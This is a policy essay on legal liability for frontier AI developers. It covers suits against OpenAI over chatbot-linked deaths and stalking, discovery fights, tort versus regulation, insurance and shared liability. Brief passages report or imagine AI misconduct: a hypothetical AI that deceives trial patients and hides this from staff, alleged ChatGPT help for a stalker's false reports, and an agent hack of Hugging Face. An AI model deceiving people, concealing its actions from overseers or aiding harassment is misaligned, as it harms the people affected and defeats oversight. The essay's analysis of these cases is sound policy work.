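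The families suing OpenAI haven't had a trial, and the public has learned little from their discovery so far. Their most damaging claims come from other sources. Ramakrishnan notes that several complaints accuse Altman of moving up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google announcement by one day. They allege that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week and that he overruled staff who wanted more time. The estate of Suzanne Adams also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing OpenAI had cut the testing short. The Washington Post had reported on the one-week testing in July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued.

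OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. The original test plans and results would be strong evidence of who is right. If the families settle before those documents become public, a protective order could keep them confidential permanently.

Musk's suit produced more evidence because it got further in court, but much of it concerned OpenAI's leadership and business plans. For example, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, testified about a memo in which he had told the board that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". His testimony is relevant to whether to trust the company's assurances about safety, though it doesn't show how OpenAI tested any particular model.

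#### One man's chats

A court can sometimes get information from a developer quickly. On April 9, 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him write false clinical reports to humiliate her. Police had arrested him in January, but he had recently left a mental health facility, and she feared he would use ChatGPT to plan violence.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn held an emergency hearing on April 13. He ordered OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's account locked until May 6 and to give the plaintiff's lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17, eight days after she sued. OpenAI had already suspended the account on April 8, when it says it first learned of the situation, so the order to keep it locked mainly prevented OpenAI from restoring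 access.

That was a real possibility if her complaint is accurate. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut the account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human reviewer restored it the next day even though the chats named people he was targeting. She also says she had reported him to OpenAI herself. The logs could help show what the reviewer saw.

The order is probably the clearest case of a private suit constraining a frontier developer before further harm occurred. But emergency orders require an identifiable danger, and this one covers a single account. A judge would be much more reluctant to decide within four days how OpenAI must redesign ChatGPT.

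#### Twenty million chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT conversations to see how often the model reproduced its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. It no longer had to keep new chats after that September.

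The two sides then fought over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. It argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case and that the newspaper was invading users' privacy. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, two years after the suit began.

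OpenAI's privacy argument was reasonable, since people tell ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else and the users in the sample had no say in the dispute. But the argument also protects the company, because experts for the families could use a similar sample to measure how often ChatGPT's safeguards fail in long conversations. That would be much better evidence about its design than a few terrible transcripts. A single family probably couldn't afford a long fight over logs, as the Times could, but the plaintiffs in the 33 San Francisco suits might be able to together.

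Some families can't get their relatives' chatbot conversations from the developer. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the complete chats between ChatGPT and the son who killed her. The Raines, by contrast, could read their son Adam's chats on his phone.

### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

A lawsuit can reveal only what a company wrote down. Ramakrishnan shares van der Merwe and colleagues' worry that fear of liability discourages developers from investigating risks, and he thinks it also discourages disclosure. A test that uncovers a danger can help a claimant prove causation, and it can support a claim for punitive damages by showing that the company knew. Drug and chemical makers have the same incentive to avoid testing, but regulators can force them to test. AI developers face much less regulatory pressure to test, and they have most of the expertise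 needed to understand the risks.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a certain flaw. If it does, the flaw has already caused $20 million in losses and will cause $30 million more unless the developer fixes it for $2 million. Testing for the flaw costs $1 million. If *e* is 0.2, fixing the flaw saves the developer $6 million in future claims. The expected net gain from testing is therefore 0.5 × ($6 million − $2 million) − $1 million, or $1 million.

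But the test results would also help the people already hurt. If the results raise *e* for past losses from 0.2 to 0.5, the developer expects to pay those people another $3 million. It would then lose $2 million on average by running the test, so it has a financial reason not to run it, even though the test would save society $13 million.

Strict liability would solve only part of the problem, because claimants would still need evidence of causation, and proof that the company knew would still tend to raise the damages. Ramakrishnan argues that it could even encourage developers to publish a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), which is the riskier kind of release. If the weights are public, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it may have logs that prove the connection. Under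 negligence, a developer that published the weights would at least risk a jury finding that choice careless.

#### The evidence

Claimants use developers' disclosures against them. In their amended complaint, the Raines draw on OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, and argue that successive versions weakened the rules on suicide. A company that had kept its guidelines secret would have been harder to accuse. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states that sued in October 2026 cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face hack.

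The best evidence that companies respond to lawsuits by suppressing research comes from Meta. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., allowed the city to use communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers, apparently to limit the company's liability. Such advice is normally confidential, but the judge applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

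OpenAI's behavior is less consistent with the theory, because it made two disclosures that could help claimants. On the day the Raines sued, it admitted that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Two months later it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

This openness may also have been self-interested. The Raines' transcripts would have exposed the weakness in long conversations anyway, and OpenAI published its estimate alongside figures showing that its newest model handled such conversations better. Disclosure can also help the defense. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI cited a public safety scorecard as evidence that it had been careful. A developer facing lawsuits may therefore publish plenty of safety research but avoid the questions whose answers could hurt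 it most.

No public evidence shows that a frontier developer skipped a particular safety test because it feared lawsuits, but this is weak reassurance because a skipped test leaves few traces. Incentives and Meta's record give good reason to believe Ramakrishnan's prediction, but the size of the effect on AI developers is still unknown.

#### Making ignorance expensive

Ramakrishnan's first proposal is that legislatures could make a developer that loses an injury suit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example above, suppose these damages raise *e* from 0.2 to 0.3 for a developer that never ran the test. The expected cost of not testing then rises by $2.5 million, which makes testing the cheaper choice again, by $500,000.

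He would also allow extra damages against a developer that had not hired independent experts to look for risks of the relevant kind. After a catastrophe, its executives and directors could be personally liable for not hiring them. Personal liability might make executives and directors more careful at a company that can easily afford ordinary damages, but it would have much less effect if the company's insurance pays the directors' damages, as it often does.

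Another proposal would penalize a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable company uses. This would give jurors a simple benchmark in an industry with few settled practices. It might also encourage developers to publish their precautions, since competitors would then have to match them or risk a larger penalty. But jurors would have no benchmark for a danger that every developer neglected.

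These penalties apply only after someone wins a suit, so they would do little about harms that victims never trace to a model, which are also the harms a developer can most easily avoid investigating. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that the penalties would fully counteract developers' incentive to stay ignorant.

### Demands on families and critics

Defendants can use discovery too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

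OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) states the company's general position that it seeks only information relevant to the case and the specific allegations. This position has some merit, because OpenAI says Adam had a mental illness before he used ChatGPT, and his friends and relatives may know about it. The damages for his death also depend partly on his relationship with his parents. But OpenAI could have asked for the names of people who knew him well. A list of everyone at the memorial includes many who could add nothing, and it forces grieving parents to expose the attendees to a call from the company's lawyers.

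Social media companies use claimants' personal history in a similar way. At Kaley's trial, Meta and Google pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse at home and to her therapist's failure to mention social media. Before the next round of trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in other teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. This evidence is often relevant, because the companies can't contest causation without discussing other causes. But every future claimant can also see from it how much privacy they would lose by suing. If one family in five decides not to sue for that reason, *e* falls from 0.1 to 0.08 even though the product hasn't changed.

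OpenAI has also demanded documents from its critics. During Musk's suit, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, several of which had opposed its plan to restructure. One was Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena that also asked for his private messages about SB 53, the California safety law for frontier developers.

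Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the litigation by filing a brief that supported part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. It was legitimate to ask whether a rival billionaire was behind the opposition, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill to find that out. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

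A subpoena like this costs OpenAI very little, but a nonprofit with a handful of employees may have to pay a lawyer and spend weeks searching its files. Some groups will presumably become more cautious about helping claimants or testifying for a bill. The legal nonprofit LASST received a subpoena but still sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack less than a year after the subpoenas became public.

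## Harms too large for a developer to pay for, and the case for regulation

LASST is suing over a hack of one company. If the same agents had cut off power to several large cities, the losses could have exceeded the value of everything OpenAI owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes defendants in this position. A company can't lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to care about the part of a loss it couldn't pay.

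A developer with $100 billion in assets might run a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. So *e*, the share of losses the developer pays for, can't exceed 0.1 for this harm, however good the claimants' lawyers are. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected loss by $500 million for society but only $50 million for the developer, so the developer would not pay $60 million for it.

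The developer has even less reason to make the disaster smaller. Cutting the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion would also save society $500 million, but it would save the developer nothing, because either disaster would take all its assets.

The $100 billion figure is realistic, since Anthropic and OpenAI each reportedly have somewhat more than that. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Either developer could roughly cover the damage from a hurricane like Katrina, but less than 1% of the cost of a pandemic like that one.

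A developer's incentive to be careful may be stronger than its assets suggest, because if it goes bankrupt, its owners also lose the value that investors place on its future profits. If the stock market values a developer at $1 trillion, its owners have much more than $100 billion to lose. But a catastrophe could destroy most of that value even if nobody sued, so only part of this incentive comes from liability.

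Some evidence from other industries suggests that judgment-proof companies take less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers in Texas. After the state made it harder for producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy, small producers did less environmental damage, and much of their output moved to larger companies with better records. The cost of a few abandoned wells could ruin those small producers, while a frontier developer becomes judgment-proof only in a disaster.

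Judges may also make a developer pay less than it can afford. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

### Negligence and strict liability when ruin is possible

Negligence and strict liability no longer give a developer the same reason to take a precaution once the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm. With no safety program, the chance of that harm is 2%. A basic program costs $10 million and lowers the chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%.

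The table adds the cost of each program to the losses that remain. The last column applies if juries excuse a developer with at least the advanced program and hold any other developer liable for the whole disaster.

| Safety program | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability | Expected cost to the developer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
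| Basic | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

The developer chooses the basic program under strict liability but the advanced one under negligence, because the advanced program then frees it from liability altogether. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers a negligence rule for catastrophic risks. He adds that such a rule helps a company's lawyers argue for caution, since they can tell executives that careful testing offers some protection against ruin.

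Neither rule leads to the comprehensive program, which is best for society. If juries demanded it, the developer would go back to the basic one. A developer with no safety program faces, at worst, a 2% chance of losing $5 billion in court. That is an expected loss of $100 million, so no liability rule can make a purely self-interested company spend $200 million on safety.

Weil prefers strict liability because he thinks negligence covers too little. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares releasing a model to driving. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger. He expects courts to be similarly unwilling to ask whether a developer should have released a poorly understood model at all.

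Ramakrishnan disagrees. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a jury could judge the release of a model the same way. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan seems right that negligence law can cover a reckless release, but jurors will find it much easier to fault a developer for leaving out a safeguard than for not delaying the release by six months.

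### A developer with nothing left to lose

Liability can make a developer more dangerous after a disaster. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets expects to owe $150 billion when the victims' case ends. If it does nothing, the victims will get $100 billion and the owners will get nothing. But it could rush out a powerful new model that has a 20% chance of earning $100 billion and an 80% chance of losing $50 billion. The owners would get $50 billion if the model succeeded and nothing if it failed, so they have a reason to take the gamble even though it would lose $20 billion on average.

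This gamble loses $20 billion on average. But the owners would have $50 billion left if it succeeded and would be no worse off if it failed, so it is worth $10 billion to them. The victims would receive $70 billion on average instead of $100 billion. These figures leave out any harm the new model might do.

Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and many failing American savings banks did it in the 1980s. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster toward superhuman AI. He thinks negligence law reduces the danger a little, because the developer might still win its case and would not want the jury to hear that it had been reckless again. Lenders or a bankruptcy court might also step in. But a case over a disaster could last for years, giving the developer plenty of time to gamble.

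The worst outcomes may not lead to any lawsuit. As Weil points out, nobody can sue over human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could leave the courts unable to function. For those harms *e* is zero, and a developer's wealth makes no difference.

### Charging for the disaster in smaller cases

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes making developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes an ordinary injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of that catastrophe.

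He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It deceives people into taking part and hides this from the staff. The drug injures 100 of them, and each loses $100,000, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each injured patient receives another $20 million. If the chance were only 1 in 100,000, the court would add $10 million in total, which would double the developer's bill.

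These awards are large enough only if the smaller accident is certain to happen and lead to a successful claim. If only one deployment in ten leads to a successful claim, a $10 million award costs the developer an average of $1 million per deployment. The court would have to award $100 million to charge the developer for the full risk.

Weil accepts that the proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 successful near-miss suits for every $1 trillion catastrophe, each would need $1 billion in punitive damages, which a frontier developer could pay. With only ten suits, each would need $100 billion, which could bankrupt the developer. Ten suits could not cover a catastrophe as costly as the pandemic, because each award would have to be $1.6 trillion.

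#### Limits in the Constitution

Weil wants courts or legislatures to allow punitive damages in cases without malice or recklessness, but neither can remove the constitutional limits on the size of those damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. A court could therefore add $10 million to a $10 million compensatory award, but almost certainly not $2 billion. If courts could add at most $90 million in each $10 million case, it would take punitive damages from about 11,000 successful suits to cover one $1 trillion catastrophe.

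The Court has allowed a much higher ratio of punitive damages to compensation when a defendant's conduct could have done far more harm than it did. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that the potential harm had to be to the plaintiff, and almost none of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt are plaintiffs in the patients' lawsuit. A legislature might have more freedom if it made the extra sum a fine paid to the state, though this would look more like regulation than tort law.

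#### Estimating the risk

A jury would also have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the higher estimate would raise the award from $10 million to $100 million. Nobody has data on such events, and each side would hire experts who supported its number. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and that they have to make it before any system has failed.

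This is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulation avoids the problem, but a court's task is harder than a regulator's. A regulator considering a $10 million safety test only needs to know whether the benefit exceeds $10 million. A court has to name a sum, so a tenfold error in its estimate of the risk becomes a tenfold error in the award. Jurors who have just heard how a system deceived sick people may also overestimate what else it might have done.

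#### Hiding the warning signs

Developers could respond by preventing only the small accidents. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million for near misses. It could spend $10 million on filters that stop nearly all of them but leave the risk of a catastrophe unchanged, or $40 million on a deeper fix that removes both the near misses and the risk of a catastrophe. After costs, the filters save it about $90 million and the deeper fix saves $60 million, so it buys the filters. The public would then have fewer warnings of a catastrophe that is just as likely as before.

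Weil recognizes the problem and would base the extra damages on how much the cheapest way to prevent the small accident also reduces the large risk. That would help, but the jury would have to make another difficult estimate.

Weil's proposal may also fail to cover incidents like the Hugging Face hack. The hack was the kind of warning he has in mind, but a plaintiff can seek punitive damages only as part of an ordinary claim, and negligence law may not provide one for that kind of intrusion. His proposal would work better if courts first adopted the broader duty of care that Ramakrishnan recommends.

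### What insurance covers

Insurance can make a developer pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. If an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion and puts the chance of paying out at 2% a year, it will charge at least $20 million a year. If better monitoring halves that chance, the premium can fall by $10 million the next year, so the developer benefits from the precaution without waiting for an accident.

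Developers already have some insurance for ordinary harms. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, describes policies for professional errors, general liability and cyber incidents. Few of these policies mention AI, but insurance brokers expect them to cover most of the problems seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions, so this coverage could shrink quickly.

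Catastrophes are largely uninsured. Trout says insurance policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for any single event.

Developers have had trouble buying as much insurance as they want. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, writes in Tufts Now that, according to a 2025 Financial Times report, OpenAI could not buy enough to cover the lawsuits it might face. Some companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers hesitate because they have little data on AI losses and fear very large ones.

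Insurers could not cover the harms discussed here even if they were willing to. Trout estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of coverage, which is 2% of a $1 trillion disaster. In 2025 he thought a sudden $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt smaller AI startups, while Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors. Both now reportedly have enough to pay it themselves. Compulsory insurance would therefore do little to make the largest developers less judgment-proof, though it could still help with smaller ones.

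#### When insurers make their clients safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else will pay. Whether the insurer offsets this depends on how closely it watches its clients and whether it charges careful ones less. According to Trout, American drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them in exchange for possible discounts became 30% safer. By contrast, the federal fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a flat tax on each barrel, so careful companies pay the same rate as careless ones.

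Nuclear power is the most encouraging example for AI. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and uses the results to set premiums. It specializes in one industry and has no competitor for certain compulsory cover, so it keeps the benefit of its own safety work. In a competitive market, a rival could offer a lower price to a client that another insurer had just made safer.

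Cyber insurance is a more discouraging example. An insurer saves money when its client avoids causing harm, but also when the client causes harm and avoids being found liable. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. He prefers strict liability partly because it leaves less room for such tactics. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it has an advantage when a developer faces ruin, but that advantage matters less for harms that insurance covers in full.

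Trout recommends requiring only the leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, for at least $2 billion each. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns, because that insurer would not be independent. Insurers told him that cover for a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the sum insured each year. He expects almost nobody to offer more than $500 million, so the government would have to push developers to create a jointly owned insurer or force insurance companies to provide one.

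Weil also favors compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not release the model. This would work much like a license, except that an insurer would make the decision. Insurers would have a financial reason to assess the risk accurately, but only for losses up to the policy limit.

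### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman would have other developers pay what the responsible one can't. If one developer caused a $300 billion disaster and could pay only $100 billion, its competitors would owe the remaining $200 billion. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which officials would estimate from factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. Similarly, when an insurance company fails, states have the surviving insurers pay its customers' claims.

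A developer responsible for a quarter of the shortfall would owe $50 billion. If it thought the chance of such a disaster at a competitor was 0.1% a year, it would expect to lose $50 million a year and would have good reason to reduce the danger, perhaps by sharing safety tools or insisting on outside audits for the whole industry. Friedman thinks developers are better at judging each other than regulators are, and he would exempt their safety agreements from competition law.

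The nuclear industry already pools liability for large accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires each reactor's owner to carry insurance. If the damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds that cover, every owner contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the combined total, about $16 billion. Weil opposes a cap for AI because, although it helps to compensate victims, it removes the incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

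Sharing the bill could make developers careless if they expected competitors to rescue them. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others would pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money. But he is not sure bankruptcy would always be desirable, since a failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery or might sell its technology to someone less careful. He therefore also considers having the others pay before the developer goes bankrupt, which it would have to repay.

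The proposal would give victims more money, but the responsible developer would be just as judgment-proof, because it would still lose at most what it owns. The new incentive would come entirely from its competitors, who may struggle to influence a company whose models and test results are secret. A disaster could also reduce the value of every AI company just when the competitors had to pay. Competitors would owe money only if a court found the responsible developer liable, so the whole industry would have a reason to help defend the developer.

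### Shavell's case for liability or regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making companies pay after an accident with setting safety rules in advance. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. These four factors are a good way to organize the dispute over AI.

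#### Who knows more about the risk

If developers understand the risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage of leaving decisions to the people who know more. Weil wants tort law to be the "centerpiece" of AI governance mainly because it makes developers bear the risks they create for others, but any such advantage in knowledge also supports his case. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so a regulator can't just list the right precautions. A rule can require developers to use known methods, but the prospect of paying for all the harm also encourages them to look for new ones.

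Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung agree that officials will know less than developers and may fall behind the technology. They still treat tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, partly because developers can misjudge risks too. If ten developers make honest but imperfect estimates of the danger of similar models, the one with the lowest estimate will be the most eager to release. The threat of liability will also deter that developer least, even though it most needs to slow down.

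*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Ball, 2025) adds that managers tend to set extreme risks aside because the costs are too large to plan for. Ball concludes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes. Where developers are overconfident, Weil proposes bringing in a more cautious insurer.

Developers do have the advantage in knowledge that Weil relies on, but it also depends on their willingness to investigate, which fear of lawsuits can discourage. By 2026 Ramakrishnan considered this problem so serious that he called liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

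#### Whether the developer can pay

Developers can pay for most of the injuries in current lawsuits, which favors liability for those injuries, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which favors regulation there. A rule can require the comprehensive safety program in Ramakrishnan's example even though no damages award could make the developer buy it. Regulators can also enforce the rule before anyone is hurt, when the developer still has money to lose and a business it wants to keep running.

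Weil proposes punitive damages to make liability work for catastrophes as well. He might be right that regulation could play a smaller role if near misses were frequent, the risk were easy to estimate and the awards were constitutional, but none of these conditions clearly holds at present.

#### Whether the developer can escape a suit

Companies also take too little care when they expect to avoid lawsuits. Some harms have no suitable plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite election interference, which does not translate easily into one person's injury. Other harms are too indirect. Weil describes a developer that publishes a model and so helps Chinese competitors catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush out a dangerous system. No court would hold the first developer liable for what OpenAI's system did.

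Weil accepts that tort law can't handle such cases and that developers might move to countries with weaker liability rules. He would use other policies to fill these gaps, while van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law to fill the gaps in regulation. Both want to combine tort law with other policies, and they disagree mainly about which to rely on more.

#### What each system costs

Regulation costs money all the time, while courts spend money only after someone sues. This usually favors liability, especially when thousands of companies would need inspecting. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so supervising them closely would cost little compared with the possible losses. Lawsuits are also expensive, as Polinsky and Shavell pointed out in the case of products liability.

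The larger harm may be that lawsuits keep useful technology from arriving. Ball notes that lawmakers limited liability for COVID vaccines and private rocket launches, and he fears that unrestricted lawsuits could seriously slow the software industry. Weil replies that liability discourages a product only when its risks begin to rival its benefits, and that governments can subsidize AI that benefits the public. His reply depends on courts measuring harm fairly well, but juries could punish visible mistakes and ignore the people whom a cautious chatbot failed to help.

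Ball suggests several alternatives. A central regulator could set standards, or an industry body could define best practices, and developers that followed them would receive protection from lawsuits. His most unusual idea is for AI systems to negotiate a contract for each business customer that divides the risk in advance. That might suit a florist who uses an AI agent to take orders, but the victims of a cyberattack would have had no chance to negotiate. Ball doubts that it would work for catastrophes, for which he would consider collective insurance or narrow technical standards.

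#### The balance for frontier AI

For ordinary chatbot injuries, Shavell's considerations don't clearly favor liability or regulation. Developers can pay damages and know their products well, but many victims never sue. For catastrophes, developers can't pay, may never face a suit, and are few enough to supervise cheaply. Only their greater knowledge favors liability, and a regulator can use that knowledge by requiring developers to investigate risks and show the results to outsiders, without telling them how to build a model.

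Ramakrishnan now recommends this kind of regulation. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, because dangerous abilities had not yet appeared and detailed rules seemed premature. He changed his mind because he thinks those abilities are now emerging. He and Ball, who disagree about much of liability law, jointly wrote in 2025 that the chief task of regulation may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks.

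In another 1984 article, Shavell showed that it is often best to combine a minimum standard with liability. The standard controls companies that could not pay or would not be sued, and liability encourages unusually dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires.

### How statutes and audits could help claimants

Regulation can also make private suits easier to win, because a statute or an audit can give jurors a standard for judging a developer's conduct, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

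California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't let injured people sue over a breach, but a breach may still be evidence in an ordinary negligence case. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. If a developer promised to test whether each model could carry out cyberattacks and skipped the test, a victim of such an attack could show the jury that promise. This could make the developer's own plan the standard of care. But that possibility also gives developers a reason to promise as little as the statute allows.

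These laws will help most current claimants less, because they aim to prevent other kinds of injury. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A law about suicidal users would help the Raines more than a catastrophe law such as SB 53.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that the voluntary AI risk guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, could already influence negligence cases. A court could ask why a developer ignored well-known advice, even though no law required the developer to follow it.

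More specific standards may arrive soon. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, so the government may have little power to punish a company that breaks them, but a private claimant could still use them in a lawsuit. If five of the companies hired auditors and the sixth did not, the sixth would have to explain to a jury why it rejected a precaution its main competitors considered reasonable.

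An audit could also give a claimant evidence. If the auditor reported a danger months before an injury, the report would show that the developer knew about it, and the auditor might be able to explain the testing to a jury. But the developer may try to keep the report from the claimant by having its lawyers commission the audit, as companies often do after a cyberattack. A law requiring developers to give audit results to a regulator would make the report harder to withhold.

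The auditors' independence matters too, because the developers will choose and pay them. If all six companies hired undemanding auditors, weak audits would become normal practice, and each company could cite its audit as evidence of care. Negligence law partly addresses this problem. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. A jury could likewise decide that every frontier developer was testing its models too little. The jury would need an expert to explain what better testing looks like, and a demanding standard written by someone outside the industry would make the case much easier to prove.
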